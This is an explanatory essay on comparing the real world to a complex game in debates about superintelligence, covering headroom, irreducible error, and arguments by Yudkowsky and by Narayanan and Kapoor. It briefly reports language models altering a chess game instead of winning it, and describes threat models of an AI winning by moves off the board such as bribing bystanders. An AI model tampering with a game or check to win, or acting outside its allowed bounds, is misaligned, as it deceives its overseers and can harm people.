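# The real world as a complex game: an analogy for superintelligence and its limits

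## What it means to compare the world to a game

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence often compare the real world to a very complex game when they argue about superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs beat every human player, often with moves that no human expected. If business, politics and war are also games, with far more moves and with rules nobody fully knows, then a superintelligence should beat people at those too, in ways people should not expect to foresee. Critics answer that chess is hard for people because people are slow at search, which means working out the consequences of possible moves before choosing one. They say many real problems are hard for reasons that a better mind would not remove.

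Both sides use "game" in roughly the sense of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which several people's choices affect one another. Turocy and von Stengel's survey *Game Theory* defines a game by its players, their preferences, their information, the actions available to them, and how these influence the outcome. In simpler terms, a game has states, moves available in each state, rules that determine the new state after a move, and a result that each player prefers or avoids.

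Suppose the owner of a small software firm is negotiating to sell it to a larger company. The owner and the company are the players. The state is everything that bears on the deal at a given moment, including the offers so far, what each side knows and the days left before the owner's bank loan is due. A move might be a new offer, a refusal, a week of silence or a phone call to a rival bidder. Contract law is one of the rules, since it makes "I accept" a binding sale. The result is either a sale at some price or no deal. If the owner already has another offer of 8 million dollars and the buyer is privately willing to pay up to 11 million, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and they are competing over how to split the 3 million difference.

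Game theory can handle some of this. The owner does not know the figure of 11 million, and game theorists represent her ignorance by grouping together the states that she cannot tell apart. A court ruling next week might halve the value of the firm's main patent, and they represent that uncertainty by adding a player called Nature, who moves at random. The full lists of moves and rules are harder to write down. The buyer could hire away the firm's two best engineers and drop the deal. The office lease could contain a clause, perhaps unread by either side, that lets the landlord cancel the lease when the firm changes hands. That clause is a hidden rule, a rule of the situation that nobody has told the player about and that the player may not know exists.

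Almost any situation with choices and consequences fits the definition of a game, so calling the world a game conveys very little unless we specify which game it resembles.

### From tic-tac-toe to the real world

Superintelligence would be worthless at tic-tac-toe. A checklist of eight rules, starting with "complete your own line if you can" and "otherwise block your opponent's", is enough for perfect play, and perfect play on both sides always ends in a draw. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, points out that even a perfect player can only draw with a person who knows the basic strategies. The argument from games works only if the world is far more complex than tic-tac-toe.

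| Game | Legal positions | Typical moves per turn | Possible games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | 4 | 255,168 |
| Checkers | about $10^{20}$ | 3 | about $10^{40}$ |
| Chess | about $4.8 \times 10^{44}$ | 35 | about $10^{123}$ |
| Go | about $10^{170}$ | 250 | about $10^{505}$ |

The number of chess positions is an estimate from *John's Chess Playground*, a 2021 project by Tromp. Most figures in the last column come from multiplying the number of choices at each turn. For example, a game of Go with 250 choices at each of 211 turns can be played in $250^{211}$ ways, a number with 506 digits.

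How much a better player gains depends on more than the size of the game. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers, like tic-tac-toe, is a draw when both sides play perfectly. A stronger player can still win at checkers because nobody can work through $10^{20}$ positions in their head, so people make mistakes that the stronger player can exploit.

The real world differs from Go in more than the number of possible states. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) considered what the proverb "Look before you leap" would require if taken to its logical extreme. A person would have to envisage every possible policy for the rest of his life, in every detail, against every possible state of the world, and then choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess on that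 principle. Instead, they confine their attention to a "small world", a piece of the problem small enough for the principle to work.

In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore turns the proverb into a test, under which a world is small if it is always feasible to look before you leap. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) also remarks that a game is a small world almost by definition. Savage thought chess was already too much, but presumably he and Binmore have different things in mind. Savage is talking about going through all the possibilities in chess, which nobody could do. But the rules of chess fix what those possibilities are, and a large enough computer could in principle list them. In a large world, nobody has the list. Binmore's example is Isaac Newton, who could hardly have been expected to explore the possibility that speeds close to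 the speed of light do not simply add up.

### How board games differ from the world

Games are handy examples because they have well-defined rules and goals, as the research group AI Impacts notes in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Board games have other convenient features, each of which matters to the comparison.

Chess and Go players see the whole state of the game, but negotiators and doctors have to act without seeing everything that matters. The computer scientist Noam Brown told Quanta Magazine that "most real-world strategic interactions involve hidden information" (*Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World*, 2018). Skill still matters when information is hidden. Brown and his adviser Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus, a poker program that could not see its opponents' cards, and in January 2017 it finished a 20-day match against four professionals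 $1.7 million ahead.

The rules of a board game also stay fixed during play, whereas laws, prices and technologies change all the time, often because some player has changed them. In *there is no hard takeoff*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), adds that the rules of Go do not include computers, and that the board is far too small to contain one. Somebody who wants to beat the stock market has to model the other traders and their computers. Hotz concludes that out-modelling the market requires more computing power than the whole market has. That seems too strong, since a trader can profit from one rival's predictable habit without modelling everybody else, but he is right that the market differs from Go.

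Goals are also harder to write down outside games. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, scored a chess win as plus one, a draw as zero and a loss as minus one, and that score was its only objective. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay in 2016 with the objective of engaging people. Racist insults served that objective well, and Tay began posting them; Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. The owner of the software firm has a milder version of this problem. She wants a high price and she wants her staff to keep their jobs, but she may not know how many dollars one job is worth to her.

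AlphaZero could also practise in simulation as often as it needed, while the owner of the firm sells it only once. It began with random moves and improved by playing against itself, which is possible because a computer can reproduce the rules of chess exactly. Chelsea Finn, who was then working on robot arms at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that all the famous results had come in settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Her robots could learn basic physics in simulation, but screwing on a bottle cap took practice with real bottles. Robots have improved a lot since 2018, but an accurate simulation still requires a lot of real-world data, and Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* bases its argument on this.

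Finally, a player is outside a board game, whereas an agent in the real world is part of it. In *Embedded Agents*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who "is playing real life". Alexei observes the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his mind. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to influence, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. A complete model would have to include Emmy herself in full detail, and their paper *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that an agent "can't fit inside its own head." *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this by modeling the agent as an automaton that runs inside the environment, which then has greater capacity than any agent in it, however large. A superintelligence's model of the world would therefore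 be incomplete too, though this doesn't determine how much better than ours it would be.

The lack of a boundary around the game can also help a clever player. In Arbital's tic-tac-toe example, the human is safe only as long as the machine cannot turn some of its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face. Every physical game of tic-tac-toe is played in a world where such moves exist. Writers who expect surprises from superintelligence call such a setting a rich domain, which means it has too many strategies for us to search and no known rule that excludes surprising outcomes.

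### Limited search and inherent difficulty

A player may do badly at a task because of limited search, meaning they lack the time, memory or method to do better, or because the task is inherently difficult. Better players have less trouble from limited search, but inherent difficulty remains for every player. It has four main sources, which behave differently enough that each is worth an example.

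- Chance: a fair coin. Over many tosses no mind will call more than about half of them correctly, if all it knows is that the coin is fair.
- Missing information: a number in a sealed envelope. Thinking harder about the envelope does not reveal the number. A resourceful player may still get it by asking the person who wrote it, or by opening the envelope, so this difficulty lasts only as long as no available move brings the information in.
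- A lost position: a bare king against a king and queen in chess. With very few exceptions, such as when the queen can be captured at once, the side with the queen can force checkmate within ten moves, and the best chess program in the world cannot prevent it. The verdict does assume a competent opponent. Erik Hoel describes a similar case in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, where a superintelligence with only its king and pawns loses to a casual player.
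- A proven cost of computation: finding the largest of a million numbers in no particular order. Any method that works by comparing pairs needs at least 999,999 comparisons, because every number except the largest has to lose at least once.

The same proven minimum number of steps can be impractical for one player and trivial for another. At one comparison per second, a person would need eleven and a half days without sleep to find the largest of a million numbers, while a laptop needs a fraction of a second. A proven minimum stops everyone only when it exceeds what any computer that anyone could build can do. Mathematicians have proved that the minimum for some games grows fast enough to pass that limit as the board gets larger.

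Most real tasks mix several kinds of difficulty, such as chance, missing information and limited search. A poker player faces chance in the deal and missing information in the opponent's hand, but also has a lot of searching to do, which is why Libratus could lose any single hand and still win the match. In the sale of the software firm, a sharper negotiator might find the clause in the lease, because the obstacle there was limited search, but she may be unable to predict next week's court ruling however sharp she is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk, Narayanan sorts the limits on human ability in a similar way, into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and limits of knowledge (as in medical research). The last of these shows how hard the sorting can be, because medical researchers lack knowledge that only experiments can supply, but someone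 also has to choose the experiments and can do so well or badly.

People can confuse these two kinds of difficulty in either direction. Someone who has seen chess programs far surpass the world champion may assume that more thinking will solve every hard problem, including those decided mostly by chance. The opposite mistake is to conclude that nobody could do better on a problem because it has defeated people for decades. Protein folding shows the risk of that conclusion. In 2018 Quanta Magazine described it as tricky in the same way as chess, because chemists knew the rules well enough to calculate particular cases, but a protein can fold in too many ways to search through them all. Two years later DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements do, having learned from known structures which shapes were likely instead of searching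 through every possibility.

### Headroom and irreducible error

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two ways headroom can be small. A task can be so easy, like tic-tac-toe, that people already do it almost perfectly. Or it can be so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well, which they call a low ceiling.

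*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* considers an extreme superintelligence, with as much cognitive ability, computing power and memory as the laws of physics allow. Any ceiling on what such a system can do also applies to every weaker one. But the existence of a ceiling doesn't show how much headroom there is above humans, who may be far below it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, complained that it conflates whether there is a ceiling with how much headroom there is. The commenter held two consistent beliefs, that superintelligence is not omniscience and that there is ample headroom above humans.

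For predictions, the ceiling has a precise form. Irreducible error is the error that remains however good the predictor is, given the information available. Let $Y$ be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, let $X$ be the information the forecaster has, and let $f(X)$ be the probability the forecaster announces. The average squared error of the forecasts then splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(E[Y \mid X]-f(X))^2\big]$$

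The variance term does not contain $f$, so no forecaster can reduce it. This is the irreducible error. The remaining term measures how far the announced probability is from the best one that the information supports, and for the best human forecaster it is the headroom. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who always announces 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, while someone who announces 70% has an error of 0.21. Greater intelligence can therefore reduce the first forecaster's error by at most 0.04.

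Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also use the term "irreducible error" in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They suggest that trained people are already close to this limit in forecasting elections, for example. They define it as unavoidable error caused by the phenomenon's own randomness, without mentioning information. The difference matters because a player can sometimes change $X$. If a high-speed camera films the bent coin as it leaves the hand, a computer may be able to work out from the spin which side will land up, which would lower the floor of 0.21 even though the coin is the same.

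## The argument from games to superintelligence and the main objection to it

People who expect a superintelligence to defeat us think that there is a lot of headroom above human beings, and chess is their favourite illustration. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, has done more than anyone else to develop the argument, in essays, encyclopedia entries and fiction going back to 2008. It has four main premises:

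1. We can be confident that a much stronger player will win without being able to predict the moves.
2. If the gap in skill is large enough, we cannot spot the stronger player's mistakes either.
3. Almost every real situation is a rich domain, and even a chess game takes place in a world where a player can win it off the board.
4. A player who knows rules that we do not know can win by moves that we would not recognize as good.

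Yudkowsky concludes that people in a conflict with a superintelligence should expect to lose and should not expect to foresee how.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays a grandmaster whom Yudkowsky calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky is far too weak a player to tell the two apart by their play. To guess Kasparov's next move, he can only pick the best move he can find himself, and he would guess the same move for Mr. G in the same position. So his belief that Kasparov is better doesn't change his predictions about individual moves, but it does lead him to put more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won.

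His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. For that he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city. The same kind of prediction is possible for a device with no intelligence. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict next week's room temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather.

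We can't predict a better player's exact moves, almost as a matter of logic. As Arbital explains, anyone who could say exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, would move next could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. We predict the winner, however, by observing a track record. We expect Kasparov to beat Mr. G because he has beaten a great many players like Mr. G, not because we worked it out from the rules of chess. A superintelligence has no such record in diplomacy or war. We could say that it is better than people at both by definition, but a better player doesn't always win, and no player can win with a bare king against a king and queen.

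### Mistakes that we cannot see

Magnus Carlsen is, by computer analysis, the strongest human chess player in recorded history. When he makes a move that looks bad to an amateur, the amateur should look for what he has missed. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, generalizes this into the idea of relative efficiency. Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob if he cannot predict how her predictions will be wrong, even though they may be. She is instrumentally efficient relative to him if he cannot predict where she will go wrong in pursuing her goals, even though she may pursue them imperfectly. Both kinds of efficiency apply only within a particular domain. At chess, Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to most people but not relative to the program Stockfish.

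Their example of epistemic efficiency is the stock market. Your uncle might buy Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he likes Super Mario, but the people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had heard of it, the first hedge fund to find out would have bought shares until the price went up. The price may still turn out to be badly wrong, but hardly anybody can predict in which direction.

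For probabilities, the definition is easy to write down. Let $Y$ again be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, let $p$ be the probability that Alice announces, and let $B$ be everything Bob knows, including $p$. Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob if

$$E[\,Y-p \mid B\,]=0.$$

Bob's best guess at Alice's error is zero, even though the error itself can be large. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens, with thousands of years more science than we have, estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their estimate would be wrong, but it would be silly for us to predict that it would be 10% too low because they forgot how light hydrogen atoms are.

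Relative efficiency is a defined term. We can observe that Carlsen and the stock market are efficient relative to most of us, but the claim that a superintelligence would be efficient relative to us at nearly everything that matters is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this takes a very large gap in ability, since a player only somewhat better than you still makes blunders that you correctly recognize. They also mention friends who made good money by predicting, before other traders did, how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices.

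Efficiency also has less to do with winning than the chess examples suggest. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is efficient relative to any mind that knows only that the coin is fair, but a child can make the same forecast. A perfect tic-tac-toe player never makes a mistake, but can only draw against someone who also makes none. We can't exploit an opponent's mistakes if we can't see them, but whether the opponent can exploit ours depends on how many we make, and therefore on how much headroom there is above our play.

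### Moves off the board

Whether a domain is rich depends on the player, since a better player might be able to search a set of strategies too large for us. Yudkowsky ranks some examples from least to most rich: tic-tac-toe as pure logic, chess and Go as pure logic, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet, and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above Go as pure logic because someone at an actual table can do things the rules don't mention.

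A chess player at a real board could annoy the opponent, bribe him with candy, switch pieces while he isn't looking, or sabotage the cameras to make him appear to have cheated. In a 2025 experiment, language models told to beat a chess engine sometimes altered the game instead of outplaying the engine. Such moves don't require great intelligence. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, once produced a radio when its users wanted an oscillator. Arbital argues that a program less capable than people can still surprise them if it searches where they have trouble looking.

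Richness matters because it undermines guarantees. The owner of the software firm has another offer of 8 million dollars, which she can accept if she refuses the buyer's. However clever the buyer is, she can get at least 8 million as long as the other offer stands, but the buyer might persuade the rival bidder to withdraw it. She can rely on her guarantee only as far as she has reason to think that nobody can do that, or anything else with the same effect.

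"Rich" is a defined term, and the claim that almost all real situations are rich is a plausible guess. Yudkowsky's working version of the claim is more cautious. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we cannot foresee all the strategies it might use, and he asks us to give at least a one-in-three probability that this describes any superintelligence with options more complicated than answering whether a mathematical statement has a proof. A one-in-three probability is high enough to justify precautions but too low to say that we should expect surprise.

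### Rules that only one player knows

Arbital illustrates the effect of hidden rules with people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cool river water over its surfaces. If somebody showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without running one or explaining it, they would not recognize it as a good plan, because they don't know that a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates at low pressure and releases the heat when a machine compresses it. Arbital calls an agent strongly cognitively uncontainable if it can win with options that we didn't imagine, couldn't invent and wouldn't understand if we glimpsed them in advance.

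The example is a fair observation about the past. Applying it to the future means assuming that the world still has important undiscovered rules and that a superintelligence would discover them well before we did. The first assumption is very likely true, because physics and biology are unfinished. The second depends on how much the discoveries rely on experiments. People learned how fluids behave under pressure through centuries of experiments as well as thinking.

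All four premises could be true and people could still do reasonably well against a superintelligence. Even if we couldn't predict its moves or find its mistakes, in a rich world with undiscovered rules, its best available strategy might be only slightly better than ours. The conclusion therefore depends on the step from "we cannot rule out a winning move" to "there is a winning move, and a superintelligence will find it". This step assumes what Heninger and Johnson call "ample headroom".

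The size of the gap also depends on which machine we mean. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that people who discuss self-improving AI sometimes assume that improvement would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. Even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and an actual machine might stop improving much earlier because of its chips, algorithms or gaps in its training data.

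### Mr. Humman and the top tier

In 2025 Yudkowsky published a short story about Mr. Humman, who denies that there is any level of chess skill above his own. He considers himself a "top-tier" player, though most people in his town would name Mr. Neumann as the local champion. Mr. Humman thinks that once players have learned all the key ideas, they have nothing important left to learn, so top-tier players differ only in their strengths. When an International Master called Mr. Assi comes to town, Mr. Humman puts his own chances against him at 40%.

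A young woman called Tessa tells him what that would require. Chess players have Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength from which one can calculate an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

An International Master has a rating of at least 2400, so an expected score of 0.4 against one requires a rating of about 2330, far above Mr. Humman's. He replies that a single number cannot summarize a playing style. Tessa then offers him a bet at three to one, which he turns down even though, by his own estimate, he would gain an average of $60 on a $100 stake.

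Mr. Assi beats Mr. Humman while playing two other people and editing an essay. Mr. Humman attributes the result to luck and proposes that they form a team, since each must have strengths the other lacks. Later he cites the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that a country can gain from trade even with a country that is worse at producing everything. Tessa answers that Mr. Assi would need longer to explain a position to Mr. Humman than to solve it himself, so the time spent explaining would cancel out any gain.

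When the conversation turns to superintelligence, Mr. Humman repeats his argument. He says that a species with language and abstract thought has reached the top tier, and that nothing can be truly smarter. The only advantage he readily grants Mr. Assi, and eventually a machine, is speed, because he can see it. He can imagine a better move only as a miracle. The story ends when mosquito-sized robots kill them both.

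Mr. Humman is a caricature, as readers complained. But the story refutes one argument against headroom, which is that if a better way of playing existed, we would have some idea of what it looked like. Mr. Humman loses to Mr. Assi without having any idea what Mr. Assi does better.

The chess-club story is much less help in showing that the world has as much room for greater skill as chess does. Tessa concedes that Elo ratings work only because chess results happen to be mostly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Games can also contain cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind suggested in 2020 that many real games look like spinning tops, with a long axis of skill and, at each level of skill, many styles that beat one another in cycles. Politics may have a long axis or a short one, and a story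 about chess isn't evidence for either.

### Why chess may be the wrong example

The main objection is that chess has unusually large room for improvement, for reasons that don't apply to most of life. In a 2023 Understanding AI article, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that chess software can always get better with more computing power because the players see everything and the rules are simple and deterministic. For most important tasks, he thought, knowledge matters at least as much. A physics student might reach the frontier of the subject after reading 20 textbooks, and reading another 180 would not take her far beyond it. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light-bulb filament, and he could not have avoided those trials by looking ahead the way a chess program does.

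When Lee put that last point to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* emphasized chess, Bostrom replied that a smarter designer might need fewer trials. If one molecular structure works only when its measurements are exactly right, the designer can look for another that works across a wide range of measurements, like Lego bricks that click into place. So a smarter designer can sometimes make up for missing information by choosing a problem in which less of it is missing. One of Lee's readers objected more broadly that the real world also has simple rules, those of physics, and differs from a game only in having a bigger tree of possible moves. But nobody can see the position of every particle the way a chess player can see the whole board.

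The fullest version of the objection comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight Columbia essay, in a section headed "Games provide misleading intuitions about the possibility of superintelligence". They argue that machines far outperform us at chess because speed is the notable limitation of human ability. A person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But most tasks do not need rapid calculation or fast reactions. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and stay in charge of the whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to far outperform people at few real tasks. They think that many of the others have high irreducible error and that people already perform them about as well as possible.

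They back this by predicting that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if those people work in teams with simple software, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that the predictions are hard to make precise, because they don't know how much to allow for familiar human weaknesses such as forecasters' poor calibration and persuaders' limited patience. But an AI without those weaknesses could do better than people, and a persuader that never tires could do much better.

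The thesis of Narayanan's slides is that "most tasks aren't like chess." The slides do not explain their three kinds of limit on human ability, but the essay and the examples suggest what he means:

| Limit | Example | What would improve performance |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Chess | More calculation, or better methods of calculation |
| Intrinsic | Writing | Perhaps very little, if the best people are near the ceiling |
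| Knowledge | Medical research | Experiments and observations that nobody has made yet |

Writing seems a doubtful example of an intrinsic limit. There is no agreed score for an essay, so we can't easily tell how far the best writers are from the ceiling, or whether there is one. The case for knowledge limits is stronger. The essay points out that AlphaZero needed only hours of practice, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Some knowledge, such as the effects of a drug or an economic policy, requires experiments on people, which societies restrict for good reasons. Thinking faster also doesn't shorten the time a drug takes to work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise lists the fact that the physical world runs in real time among the limits on superintelligence.

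Narayanan and Kapoor also think that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is a better thing to measure than "intelligence". Our bodies and brains have changed little since prehistoric times, but people have gained power through knowledge and tools, so we are in a sense superintelligent compared with our ancestors. The air conditioner example fits this account fairly well. The engineer who can design one has much the same brain as the people in the 11th century who can't make sense of the sketch, but she can draw on nine hundred years of other people's discoveries.

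### Diminishing returns to reasoning

Heylighen (2026) extends the objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems. But most of our decisions concern systems whose future is uncertain, such as societies, markets and ecosystems. He thinks extra reasoning brings diminishing returns there because reliable information runs out. For example, crime statistics may show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system, however intelligent, could use them to predict which individual will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has moment-to-moment data on people's feelings and circumstances.

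This seems right, but returns can diminish and still be positive. Heylighen does not measure how quickly they diminish or where people are on the curve now. He relies on Narayanan and Kapoor for the claim that AI may not do much better than human experts.

He also argues that no machine could find the best plan by checking every possibility. Even chess has more possible sequences of moves than there are particles in the universe, and real life has no limit to what could happen next. An AI that set out to remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, nesting birds, software bugs and endless other problems, and then how the remedies for each affect the others.

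But chess also has too many possible sequences of moves to examine, and chess programs still beat us because they only have to choose better than we do. Heylighen himself explains that language models avoid the explosion of possibilities by concentrating on the most plausible next steps. *From AGI to ASI* makes the more general point that limits on computation often apply to the worst case, while approximate solutions can do well with far less computing. The number of possibilities rules out a perfect plan for taking over the world, but it has little bearing on whether a machine's plans could be much better than ours.

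*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) tries to quantify the advantage of intelligence. It compares how quickly an ordinary agent and a superintelligent one find productive actions among a set of hypotheses. When the task is easy, the superintelligent agent is only 1.8 times as fast, because even random choices soon succeed. When 75% of the hypotheses are noise, it is 7.5 times as fast. The gap widens mostly because the ordinary agent wastes time on dead ends, while the superintelligent agent's time rises only from 12 steps to 13.

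The paper presents this as a dilemma for people who expect AI to improve explosively, since intelligence gives a large advantage only when there is a lot of uncertainty, and uncertainty also limits what intelligence can do. Its own figures don't show much of a dilemma, because in the harder case the superintelligent agent is far ahead and still finishes quickly. The paper's better point is that this agent is an oracle that knows how good a hypothesis is before testing it. No real agent with incomplete knowledge can do that, so 7.5 is the upper limit on a real agent's advantage in this setup, and the actual advantage could be anywhere below that.

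### Replies to the objection

The simplest reply comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and colleagues. They agree that some error is irreducible but see no reason to place the limit at the human level. They say there isn't really a human level, because the best forecaster in a village of 100 is worse than the best in a city of a million, who is worse than the best in the world. Methods also improve. Someone looking for the limit of political forecasting in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, later to "superforecasters", the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and later still to teams of them. There is also no particular reason for evolution to have made us as good at forecasting as possible.

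Given this history, we should be suspicious of anyone who claims that the current champions are as good as possible. But it doesn't show how much room for improvement remains, since improvements can continue for a long time while getting smaller. Alexander and colleagues partly concede this, saying that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the room for improvement there may not be very large.

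*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay by the blogger oliviahelens, disputes the emphasis on speed and argues that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been partly falsified. One of its counterexamples is protein structure, where human accuracy was stuck at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%. The earlier methods already ran on computers, so they evidently lacked more than faster calculation. The other is mathematics, where AI has found new proofs for problems that people had already had years to think about.

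Both examples refute the idea that machines surpass us only where speed matters. They are weaker evidence against the claim that most tasks aren't like chess. A proof is either correct or incorrect, and checking it involves no chance or hidden information. Protein folding also has known rules, and AlphaFold could learn from measured structures. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore group both with chess, as tasks where computational limits hold humans back, and keep the rest of their position. But they would have to accept that this group is larger and includes some of the most valuable problems in science.

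The essay also objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor compare people with AI. They deny that AI can usefully be called more intelligent than a person who has AI to help. But if the human side always includes the AI, every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement on the human side. After Deep Blue beat him, Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team, and he argued for years that such teams were stronger than the best programs alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless by around 2013. A team of Stockfish and a five-year-old is as strong as Stockfish if the child never interferes, so a team's strength doesn't show who is making the decisions.

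### How much of the world is chance?

The most important reply in *AI is Not Normal Technology* is that we cannot tell, with our lesser understanding, how much of the world is chance. Suppose it rains on half the days in some town, and a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, and her average squared error is 0.25. Her record doesn't show whether rain there is as random as a coin toss or whether a barometer would predict most of it. Her error sets an upper limit on the irreducible error given the information available to her, but no lower limit. Someone who forecasts better with the same information would lower that upper limit, but if nobody does, either there is no better method or nobody has found it.

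Showing that a forecast's error is irreducible takes more than a history of human failure. The evidence could come from a proof, a physical theory of how quickly small uncertainties grow, or control over the source of the randomness, as with a well-shuffled deck. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, by Kaj Sotala, quotes the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence on such forecasts. Lawrence writes that beyond a certain point in the future, "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates." Sotala replies that limits to prediction do not imply that people are close to those limits.

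Not knowing how much of the world is chance also counts against the argument from games, because it means we can't say that intelligence can control most of the world. Yudkowsky has shown that if the gap in ability were large enough, we couldn't foresee how we would lose, and that our failure to imagine better play isn't evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that the size of the gap in chess is poor evidence of its size in politics or medicine. Neither side has established how large the gap would be in those fields, and I don't see how anyone could without measuring it task by task.

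Even if we could measure headroom reliably, we still wouldn't know how much of it an AI needs to win. Suppose that an AI wins 52% of a series of independent, even-money bets against people, so that chance decides nearly everything and people are almost at the limit. After 100 bets, the AI has about a 62% chance of being ahead. After 10,000, it is almost certain to be ahead. Such a small advantage matters little to the owner of the software firm, who sells only once and may be lucky or unlucky, but it matters a great deal to a buyer who negotiates thousands of such deals.

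## What complexity theory says about hard games

The most precise evidence about which problems are hard for every player comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A proof that a problem requires some minimum amount of work covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet, so a superintelligence can't get around it. Some critics think these minimums will keep any AI from doing much better than people.

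### Games with a settled result

Chess has a fixed result under perfect play, although nobody knows what it is. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published in an early form in 1913. The theorem covers every two-player game that must end after a finite number of moves, involves no chance and lets both players see the whole state. In any such game, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

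The usual proof is called backward induction. Start with the finished positions, whose results follow from the rules, and score each one as 1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. Then take the positions one move before the end. If it is White's turn, the position is worth as much as the best position White can move to, and if it is Black's turn, it is worth as much as the worst one for White. Now go back another move and do the same again. In symbols, the value of a position $s$ is

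$$v(s)=\begin{cases}\max v(s') & \text{if White is to move}\\ \min v(s') & \text{if Black is to move}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ ranges over the positions that the player can reach in one move. Because the game is finite, this process eventually gives a value to the starting position.

Chess meets the theorem's conditions because a game ends in a draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Poker doesn't, since the players can't see each other's cards. So a chess player who loses from a drawn position loses because of limited search, not chance or missing information. The theorem also implies that if chess is a draw with perfect play, even a superintelligence can't beat an opponent who never makes a mistake.

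Mathematicians can sometimes prove who wins a game without finding the winning moves or relying on a track record. In Chomp, two players take turns biting a rectangular bar of chocolate. A player chooses a square and eats it, along with every remaining square above it, to its right, or both. The bottom left square is poisoned, and whoever eats it loses. Suppose the second player could always win. Then the second player would have a winning reply even if the first player began by eating only the top right square. But every bite removes the top right square, so the first player could have opened with that reply and left the same position. The second player therefore can't have a winning strategy, and by Zermelo's theorem the first player must have one. Nobody knows a general rule for finding the winning first bite.

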